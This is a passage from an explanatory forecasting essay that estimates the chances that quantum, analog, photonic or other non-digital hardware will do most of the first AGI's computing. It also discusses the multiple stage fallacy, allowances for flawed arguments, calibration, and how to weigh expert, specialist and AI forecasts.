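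Each Z1 chip has only 215,904 adjustable connections, which serve as weights. A cluster with a billion p-bits would need about 3,700 chips and have around 800 million connections. The largest Llama 3 model has about 500 times as many weights.

Extropic has claimed savings of up to 10,000 times over GPUs for suitable work, but it estimates just over 100 times for language models. To reach that figure, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) redesigns the transformer so that each output has only four incoming connections, and uses a digital chip for the operations that Z1 can't do. Extropic calculated the 100-fold saving for hardware that customers don't yet have, and for a new family of models that would have to become as capable as ordinary ones.

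### Living neurons and brain emulation

In 2022 researchers from the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a regular pulse after a hit and a random one after a miss. Within five minutes they kept the ball in play longer than neurons without feedback, though they still played badly. Since 2025 the company has sold a self-contained system, the CL1, for about $35,000. It keeps neurons alive for up to six months.

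Neurons use very little energy and can learn from little experience. But nobody can load a trained model into them, and whatever they learn dies with them, so Hinton's problem applies in full. A human brain also has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the culture that played Pong.

The main obstacle to brain emulation is measuring the brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain's individual neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, the nominal speed of a thousand H100s. A more detailed simulation might need 10,000 times as much computing.

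In 2024 a collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. Another team turned the wiring into a simulation that correctly predicted which neurons help the fly respond to sugar. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue take up 1,400 terabytes, and the whole brain is more than a million times larger. Even a perfect wiring diagram wouldn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning.

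In Müller and Bostrom's survey, none of the most-cited AI researchers who answered chose brain emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, but 46% of respondents at an AGI conference did. If the first AGI were an emulation, it would probably run on digital chips, so most of emulation's probability belongs in the digital total.

### Why a useful part may still be a small part

A quantum computer only slightly better than a digital one would be of little use to AI, because users would still have to load the data and read out the results. By contrast, an analog or photonic chip can do the multiplications in a few layers while the GPU beside it does everything else. Companies can test the chip on one product and buy more if it saves money. These chips are therefore far more likely to do some of the computing than most of it.

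The question proposed earlier measures computing by cost, which widens the gap. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a digital system's cost goes on work that a new chip can do *s* times more cheaply. The new chip's share of the bill is then

(*f*/*s*) / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If *f* is 80%, the results are:

| How many times cheaper | New total cost | New chip's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
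| 10 | 28% | 29% |
| 100 | 21% | 4% |

A new chip ten times cheaper would do four fifths of the original work, yet the judges would still call the system digital. Owners could spend the savings on a larger model, but the new chip's share would stay the same unless they redesigned the model to give the chip more work. Answering the companion question about spending the same money on digital chips alone would show how much the new chip mattered.

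Timing lowers the chances further. The next table uses the latest illustrative dates for AGI, with made-up but plausible chances for analog chips in each period.

| AGI arrives | Chance of that date | Analog chips used at all | Analog chips most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 60% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2029–32 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 2033–40 | 12% | 50% | 5% |
| After 2040 | 8% | 65% | 8% |

Weighting each row by the chance of its date gives 17% for "used at all" and 1.5% for "most of the cost".

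### Illustrative ranges

Nobody seems to have published careful probabilities for each of these paths. Manifold's traders gave 15% to "Other", which covers all of them and, the market's creator ruled, quantum hybrids too. The ranges below are rougher than the calculation for analog chips, and naming so many candidates tends to inflate their total, so they have to fit within the 2% to 8% set beforehand. The ranges for "most of the computing" add up to about 1% to 5%, which leaves room for mixtures and for hardware that isn't listed. The neuromorphic row excludes digital chips such as Loihi 2, and the photonic row excludes hardware that uses light only to carry data.

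| Path | Used at all | Most of the computing | The fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog chips | 8–30% | 0.5–2.5% | They do the multiplications AI already needs, but the densest one tested is only about 1.5 times as efficient as an H100 |
| Photonic chips | 5–20% | 0.2–1% | Converting between electricity and light uses most of the energy |
| Thermodynamic chips | 2–10% | 0.1–0.7% | Language models need a redesign to run on them |
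| Neuromorphic chips | 2–8% | 0.1–0.5% | The most developed ones are digital |
| Living neurons | Under 0.1% | Under 0.001% | Nobody can copy a trained model into them |
| Brain emulation | 0.1–0.5%, on any hardware | Under 0.05%, on non-digital hardware | Researchers can't yet measure a human brain in enough detail |

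## Combining the steps and checking a very small probability

A quantum computer will do most of the first AGI's computing only if three things happen, and the illustrative forecaster can now assign a probability to each.

1. A large enough quantum computer arrives before AGI. The table of dates gave this a probability of 0.13.
2. If so, someone has also found an algorithm that beats digital chips on most of AI's work. The forecaster gave 20% to a better than quadratic speedup and 50% to its surviving error correction, which makes 0.1.
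3. If both of these are true, the speedup is decisive, so that the quantum computer accounts for more than half the computing cost of the first system to pass the tests. An illustrative figure is 0.3.

The last number is low because developers will have spent years on digital software and may already be close to a digital AGI. They might also use the quantum computer only for training, which doesn't count under the question proposed earlier. Or the quantum computer might do its share of the work so cheaply that it accounts for less than half the cost.

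0.13 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0039, or about 0.4%

The forecaster started with 5%, more than ten times the combined estimate of 0.4%. Switching to the lower figure straight away would be a mistake, because multiplying a string of guesses often gives too low an answer, and the reasoning behind the guesses may be wrong.

### How multiplying goes wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each stage, which made his chance of surviving all six 0.5⁶, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Silver's argument a clear example of a mistake forecasters should avoid.

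jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, which is that the probability of each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones went through. A candidate who survives five stages has turned out stronger than expected, so the sixth is no longer a coin toss. If the chances rise from 50% through 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to 95%, the product is 14%.

The answer will also be too low if the list leaves out another way to reach the same result. And people are often reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%, so the more steps they list, the smaller the product. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%.

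But guessing the total directly has a bias of its own. In a passage reprinted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and don't adjust far enough. jefftk adds that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of steps to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and do much better than if they guessed the total. He wanted more examples before deciding that the method usually does harm.

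### Ten factors and another 0.4%

By coincidence, a much-debated forecast about AGI also came to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They multiplied ten factors:

| By 2043, if the earlier steps succeed | Probability |
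|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| An AGI doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
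| Economic depressions don't | 95% |

Critics objected that several of these problems would make AGI harder to build, not impossible, and that good luck with one factor could make up for bad luck with another. One compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. Another pointed out that a war over Taiwan might speed AI up, while the list includes only the damage it would do. The same critic thought a historical rate of depressions was a poor guide to a world in which AI already did much of the work.

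Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their percentages do depend on the earlier steps. Their figure for chip production, for example, would be far below 46% in a world that wasn't on its way to AGI. The 70% for wars is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, so it allows for wars that do little harm. They had also tested the method with a deadline of 2100 and got 41%, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number.

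This is a better answer to the objection that the steps were treated as independent than to the one about luck. But the five kinds of derailment matter less than the argument about them suggests, since leaving them out would raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%. The 16% for running costs matters more, and it relies on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Dettmers used the upper figure, which Byrnes thought far too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for AGI needing much less computing than a brain, but a lower estimate for the brain would still raise the 16%.

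They argue that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors, though they think other hardware could have a substantial chance by 2100. Ted Sanders had studied possible successors to the transistor, including quantum and photonic computing, for his doctorate in applied physics.

### Checking the three quantum steps

The quantum calculation has only three factors, but it can go wrong in the same ways. A late AGI makes the first two steps more likely, so they aren't independent. If 2027, 2030, 2036 and 2045 stand for the four periods in the table of dates, the rule for runs gives a 10% chance that somebody finds the algorithm before AGI arrives. If we count only the cases in which the quantum computer arrives before AGI, the chance is 29%.

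Using the 10% would therefore give about a third of the right answer. The 20% is closer because it comes from a forecaster who assumed AGI would arrive later. The forecaster also lowered the estimate to account for the mathematical limits on quantum algorithms, and the same adjustment would reduce 29% to 24%. Using 24% raises the final product only to about 0.5%.

Routes to AGI that the calculation leaves out are a bigger problem. Digital chips might hit physical limits before they produce AGI, as Dettmers expected, and AGI would then need other hardware. The earlier estimate gave other hardware 1.25% from such cases. If a third of that belongs to quantum computers, adding it roughly doubles their 0.4%. Someone might also invent a kind of quantum AI that isn't based on neural networks, and nobody can say how likely that is. A forecaster can add such routes one at a time or make a single allowance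 for everything the calculation has missed, but doing both would count some of them twice.

### Allowing for a broken argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to make a single allowance. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

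P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is badly wrong, and one in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure.

For the quantum estimate, take a 10% chance that the argument is broken, and a 10% chance of a quantum AGI if it is:

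0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.36%, or about 1.4%

Nearly three quarters of this total comes from cases in which the argument is wrong, so further work on the three steps would change it little. Halving the 0.4% would only lower the total to 1.2%.

Doubts about an estimate of 0.4% should usually raise it, because the true probability can be at most 0.4 percentage points lower but could be much higher. For the same reason, doubts about an estimate of 99.6% should usually lower it.

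#### How often arguments are broken

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on errors in careful work. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

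Their main examples come from particle physics. Before an American collider opened, physicists calculated that its yearly chance of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

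The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument can still have the right conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black hole disaster at another collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure vastly smaller than the chance that it is wrong.

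Ord and colleagues recommend judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In the quantum case, the theory is quantum mechanics together with proofs such as Zalka's, and a 1% chance of error probably overstates the risk. The arithmetic is short, so a 1% allowance for error is enough there too. The model is much weaker, because it assumes that AGI will resemble today's neural networks and that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would be roughly large enough for AI. If the model has an 8% chance of being badly wrong, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.99, or about 90%.

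The 10% chance of a quantum AGI if the argument fails is harder to justify and is probably too high. A flaw in one step would not raise the probability that far. If the chance of a useful algorithm turned out to be 50%, for example, the product would be 0.13 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, because the quantum computer would still have to arrive in time. The probability would reach 10% only if the forecaster were wrong about several things at once or had missed a whole route. The table shows the estimate for other choices.

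| Chance the argument is broken | Quantum 5% if so | Quantum 10% if so | Quantum 20% if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |

A forecaster can still defend 5%, but only if they think that the argument is quite likely to be wrong and that quantum computers are quite likely to succeed if the argument is wrong.

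#### What AI's discoveries change

In 2026 AI overturned decades-old expert beliefs about algorithms. This doesn't affect proofs such as Zalka's. But the low probability of a useful quantum algorithm is also based on nobody having found one in 31 years, which is weaker evidence if human researchers were missing things that AI can find. Raising the chance of a broken argument from 10% to 15% seems reasonable, and that change alone would bring the estimate to 1.8%.

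AI can also find better algorithms for digital chips. Each one raises the performance that quantum computers must beat, and some may bring a digital AGI closer. If this lowers the chance of a quantum AGI from 10% to 7% in the cases where the argument fails, the estimate returns to 1.4%. Better algorithms in general are therefore no reason to expect a quantum AGI, though an algorithm that digital chips can't match would help quantum computers.

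### How often the nearly impossible happens

Experts' past forecasts are another reason not to trust very small probabilities. From 1984 to 2004, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called certain did not. Leonard Mlodinow gives these figures in a *New York Times* review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

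That doesn't mean a forecaster should replace 0.4% with 15%. Giving 15% to each of the seven rivals to digital chips on the original list would add up to 105%. Researchers also tend to ask about things that are in real doubt, because they can't identify good forecasters by asking questions with obvious answers. Experts who say "almost impossible" are therefore wrong more often on these questions than on ordinary unlikely events. Tetlock has also complained that people exaggerated how badly the experts did. They did little better than guessing on many questions, but not on all.

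Tetlock later ran tournaments for American intelligence agencies, but these provide even less evidence about very small probabilities. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organisers chose events they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his co-authors expect the methods that improved those forecasts to help less as events become rarer, and admit that nobody knows where the improvement stops.

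*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about distant, unlikely changes. It scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, about as far off as 2050 is now. Specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Still, expertise can sometimes help with predicting rare events decades away, though whether it helps with computer hardware is unknown.

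The same study warns that people underestimate how quickly small yearly chances build up. If something has a chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

Someone who gives a useful quantum algorithm a 1% chance each year should therefore give it a 21% chance over the 24 years to the end of 2050. If 21% seems absurd to them, they should either lower the yearly estimate or accept the higher total.

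### How many questions it takes

The arrival of AGI will provide very little evidence about whose forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gave quantum computers a 1% chance, another gave them 5%, and AGI turns out to run on digital chips. The forecasters had given non-quantum outcomes 99% and 95%, so the evidence favours the first by 99 to 95, or 1.04 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first by 51% to 49%. A quantum AGI would favour the second by 5 to 1, but both forecasters consider that outcome unlikely.

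It takes many similar questions to tell the two apart. Each answer multiplies the odds between them, so the logarithms of those odds add up. If events of this kind really happen 5% of the time, each question adds on average

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.041

in favour of the 5% forecaster. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln(20), which is about 3.0, so the forecasters would need about 73 questions. If the events happen only 1% of the time, each question adds on average

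0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.025

in favour of the 1% forecaster, and they would need about 121.

These averages assume that the questions are unrelated. A forecaster would need more questions if they were about the same technology, because one breakthrough could settle several at once. Telling 0.4% from 1.4% would take about 400 to 600 questions, so a forecaster has almost no chance of learning from experience whether the correction for argument error was the right size.

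*False Dichotomy Alert* reports an objection that it might take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about rare catastrophes. Technology forecasters can check their calibration sooner by asking about smaller events with early deadlines, such as whether a named company will deliver its error-corrected machine on time, or whether any leading AI lab will announce by the end of next year that it has trained a model on photonic chips. Someone who answers 25 unlikely-sounding questions a year could tell 1% from 5% in about three to five years.

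Such a record may help predict a forecaster's later accuracy. In Tetlock's tournaments, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But those questions were mostly about politics and avoided very small probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says that practice in calibration carries over only modestly to other subjects. The best practice questions are therefore about unlikely events in computing, including a few about AI algorithms.

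### Making the paths add up to 100%

The estimates for digital chips, quantum computers and the other candidates were calculated separately, so they need not add up to 100%. Multiplying many steps can make a probability too small, while adding many paths can make it too large. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that this happens when each alternative in a long list gets a slightly generous probability. Here, one extra percentage point for each of seven unlikely paths adds seven points, more than all seven deserve together. The tendency to give every option an equal share, described earlier, makes this mistake easy.

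The starting range for digital chips, 87% to 93%, was based on later dates for AGI than those in the current table. With the current dates, the rule for runs gives digital chips 95%. Quantum computers get 1.4%, and the midpoints of the earlier ranges for analog, photonic, thermodynamic and neuromorphic chips add up to 2.8%. That leaves 0.8% for mixtures and everything else.

| Hardware that accounts for most of the computing cost | Illustrative probability |
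|---|---|
| Digital chips | 95% |
| Quantum computers | 1.4% |
| Analog chips | 1.5% |
| Photonic chips | 0.6% |
| Thermodynamic chips | 0.4% |
| Non-digital neuromorphic chips | 0.3% |
| No single kind | 0.5% |
| Anything else, including living neurons | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% |

All of these probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by the end of 2050. If the forecaster raises the probability for quantum computers to 3%, the extra 1.6 points have to come from the other rows. Shrinking those rows in proportion takes about 1.5 points from digital chips and less than a tenth of a point from all the rest.

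## Weighing another person's estimate

The illustrative forecaster has reached 1.4% for a quantum AGI, while Moreno, a specialist in quantum algorithms, said 5%. A specialist's disagreement is a reason to move, though not necessarily all the way. One way to choose a point in between uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds are 0.0142 for 1.4% and 0.0526 for 5%. If *w* is the weight the forecaster gives the other person, then

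new odds = (own odds)^(1 − *w*) × (their odds)^*w*

| Weight for Moreno | New probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 5% |

Choosing *w* is harder. The choice should depend on what the other person knows, what they stand to gain, how firm their number is, and where it came from.

### Which part of the question they know

The quantum calculation had three steps: the machine arrives before AGI, somebody finds a suitable algorithm, and the speedup is decisive. A quantum algorithms researcher knows which speedups exist, while a machine learning engineer knows what computations AI involves and how readily developers would switch hardware. Neither has had much practice predicting dates.

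Asking people about the step in their own field is therefore better than asking them about the total. If a quantum algorithms researcher persuaded the forecaster to lower the chance of a useful algorithm from 0.1 to 0.05, the product would fall to 0.2%, and the final estimate, which allows for the argument being wrong, would fall to 1.2%.

Even within a specialty, some predictions are easier than others. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes predictions about progress that depends on hard work from predictions about progress that depends on new ideas. Project managers are often good at estimating how long other people's projects will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Adding qubits is mostly hard work, while finding a quantum algorithm for AI would take a new idea. A specialist can say with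 confidence that no such algorithm exists today, but with much less confidence that none will exist in 2040.

Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, thought it was easier to predict what machines will do than how they will do it. For example, it is easier to predict how much computing a dollar will buy in twenty years than what kind of chip will supply it. This is a reason to be somewhat doubtful of everyone's hardware forecasts, including those of specialists.

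### What they stand to gain

A person's stake in a prediction makes it less informative if they would be about as likely to make it whether or not it was true. Suppose a neutral expert would predict a quantum AGI 60% of the time if one were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. The prediction should multiply the odds by 3, which raises a probability of 1.4% to 4.1%. Someone who sells quantum computers might make the same prediction 90% of the time if a quantum AGI were coming and 80% if it weren't. That multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the probability from 1.4% to 1.6%.

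Statements against a person's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. One example is the Google researchers' demonstration of how little a quadratic speedup helps. Moreno's case is less clear. According to *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, the quantum company had offered Moreno 10,000 stock options worth about $5 to $10 each, which gave Moreno a reason to hope that quantum computers would be useful for everything. But Moreno also wanted to move into AI safety, and that was easier to justify if quantum computing didn't matter to AI safety.

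People with a stake in the outcome often know things that outsiders don't, so their stake doesn't prove their estimates wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. The leaders had seen unreleased models and had some power to make their predictions come true.

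### How firm the number is

A credence's resilience is how little we would expect it to change if its holder learned more. Two people might both say 5%, one after seeing 1 success in 20 comparable cases and the other after seeing 50 in 1,000. One more success would raise the first person's estimate to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the second's to 51/1,001, or 5.1%. The second person's estimate is far more resilient, so it deserves more weight.

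There are no past arrivals of AGI to check an estimate against, so the practical test is to ask people what their estimate might be after another month of work. The possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current estimate, or the person should change it now. Someone at 5% might see a two-thirds chance of ending at 2% and a one-third chance of ending at 11%, in which case the 5% is not very resilient. Someone who expects to end between 4% and 6% either knows the subject well or is overconfident.

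The time someone has already spent gives a rough idea of which it is. Few forecasters disclose as much as Sevilla, who says how long each part of *Quantum Computing*, a report for philanthropists, took. The whole report took about 80 hours, but much of that went on cryptography, biosecurity and other uses. The part on AI drew on about a month of work, counting earlier research. Sevilla, who had a background in mathematics and computer science and had taken some courses on quantum computing, checked claims with experts and called the results educated guesses.

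Someone whose estimate never changes may just be stubborn. Muehlhauser sometimes changed people's minds about one of the reasons they gave for their AI forecasts, but the forecasts rarely changed, so they had probably never depended on those reasons. He suspected the same was true of his own forecasts. It is worth asking people which of their reasons matters most, and what their estimate would be if that reason turned out to be wrong.

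Surveys that question the same people more than once can measure how much their estimates change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025, and again nine months later, how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, towards the experts' first average, so the experts' earlier view was more resilient on this question.

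### Whether it is their own number

A person's independent impression is what they would believe from their own study alone. Their all-things-considered view also takes other people's views into account. Both are useful, but mixing them counts some opinions twice. Suppose Anna's own study leads her to 1% and Ben's leads him to 9%. Anna hears Ben's number and moves to 5%. Someone who then averages Anna's 5% with Ben's 9% gets 7%, although the two independent impressions average 5%. Asking Anna what she thought before she heard from Ben avoids this error.

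The overlap is often harder to see. Muehlhauser noticed that surveys of AI experts gave roughly the same dates as simple projections of when computers would match the brain. But the best-known projections, by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had circulated for years, and many of the experts may have drawn on them. About 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from only three groups, one of them a close-knit circle of futurists.

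Sevilla's conclusion about quantum computers fits Moreno's low estimate, but it isn't independent support for it. Sevilla concluded that quantum computers would affect AI much as extra ordinary computing power would, as a service that programmers could call on without changing how they design algorithms. For the full reasoning about AI alignment, he refers readers to a 2019 paper that he and Moreno wrote together. Moreno links to the same paper twice in forum replies and calls Sevilla a friend.

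Whether two people studied the same evidence can make a large difference. Suppose both started at 10% and moved to 5% after studying the subject. Each person's evidence multiplied the odds by about 0.47. If they studied different evidence, someone who also started at 10% should multiply the odds by 0.47 twice and end at 2.4%. If they studied the same evidence, the right answer is 5%, because the second estimate adds no new information.

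Moreno and Sevilla fall somewhere in between. Sevilla thought it unclear whether the overhead of quantum hardware would cancel its speedups. By 2022 Moreno was confident that it would, at least for quadratic speedups. That conclusion is useful, but anyone who has worked through the published calculations already knows it. For such a reader, Moreno's 5% estimate rests mostly on a familiar argument.

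### Five estimates

| Estimate | Knows most about | Stake | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno | Quantum algorithms | Mixed | The chance of a useful speedup |
| Sevilla | Mathematics and forecasting | None obvious | A check on Moreno's reasoning, but not a second vote |
| Dettmers | GPUs and neural network training | None obvious in quantum computing | The limits of digital chips |
| Neven | Quantum hardware and algorithms | Leads Google's quantum AI lab | What quantum computers will be able to do |
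| Manifold market | Unknown | Play money | Very little |

Moreno gave the 5% in a quick reply to a forum comment, though it drew on years of doctoral research. Moreno admitted that the prospects for trainable quantum circuits were still "a bit too much in the air", so the number was not very resilient in 2022. The forecaster has already used Moreno's main argument, so might give the number a weight of 10%. That would raise the forecaster's estimate from 1.4% to 1.6%. This change is smaller than the uncertainty about how often arguments like this one fail, so the forecaster can reasonably stay at 1.4%.

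Dettmers gave no probability for a quantum AGI, only dates that depended on quantum error correction, which is outside his specialty. His claims about moving data between chips deserve much more weight. He published his calculations, so Byrnes could check them and find the weak point. A stranger's argument is often more useful than their estimate because other people can check it.

Neven's estimate is the hardest to weigh because he knows more about quantum computers than nearly anyone and also has more to gain. He may have seen unpublished results from Google's machines. But his forecast depends on an algorithm that nobody is known to have found, and running a quantum lab gives him no special insight into when someone will find it. A sensible reader would give much more weight to his evidence about hardware than to his prediction about AI.

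With so few traders in the market, the steady price more likely reflects inattention than resilience. The dispute over hybrids is another reason to give the price little weight.

### Who forecasts well

Tetlock's study, which ran from 1984 to 2004, gives little reason to trust forecasters for their credentials. Specialists predicted events in their own fields no better than well-read outsiders did. People who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

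Armstrong and Sotala explain why AI should be especially hard to predict. Experts do well when their tasks repeat and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Predicting AGI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. Armstrong and Sotala advise preferring experts who break a problem into parts, make predictions that others can check, and state their reasoning as a model.

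Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly reported that experts' and non-experts' predictions looked the same in a collection of 95 dates for human-level AI. Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the column they used to identify experts recorded the kind of reasoning behind each prediction. At least five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession. In the new grouping, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. A forecaster who asks only people trying to build AGI will therefore tend to hear earlier dates than one who also asks other AI researchers.

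Better evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, but more accurate on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

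| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The rapid improvement of language models explains the results of all four questions, so the evidence is closer to that from one question than to that from four unrelated ones. One question would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, while four unrelated questions would favour them by about 65 to 1.

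Todd found the same order in 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

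Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. These forecasters were predicting scores on known tests, which is easier than predicting when AI will do something new.

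Choosing the most accurate forecasters doesn't settle questions about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risks of this century. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predict that nothing will change, or predict that the current trend will continue. Under either rule, AI would stay on digital chips, so anyone who gives another kind of hardware a high probability needs good, specific reasons.

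If you ask only one expert, you also miss much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's answer and half from disagreement between experts. Variances add, so the panel's combined spread is about √2, or 1.4, times as wide as a typical expert's own range.

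### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about 1 true answer fall below their low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the approximate probability that such an expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored did.

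| Answers in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The last expert's ranges were much too narrow, since half the answers fell outside them. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so nobody can score well just by giving enormous ranges. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight, and the method averages the other experts' estimates in proportion to their weights.

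For AGI hardware, the test questions might be about the error rate of Quantinuum's next machine or the computing power of the AI chips sold next quarter. The scores would identify people who know the industry and admit what they don't know, but they would be less useful for identifying who can foresee a new algorithm.

A recent contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters shows how much it can help to select the best forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be chance, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

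### Asking an AI

AI forecasts are now worth consulting. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In a 2015 study, superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

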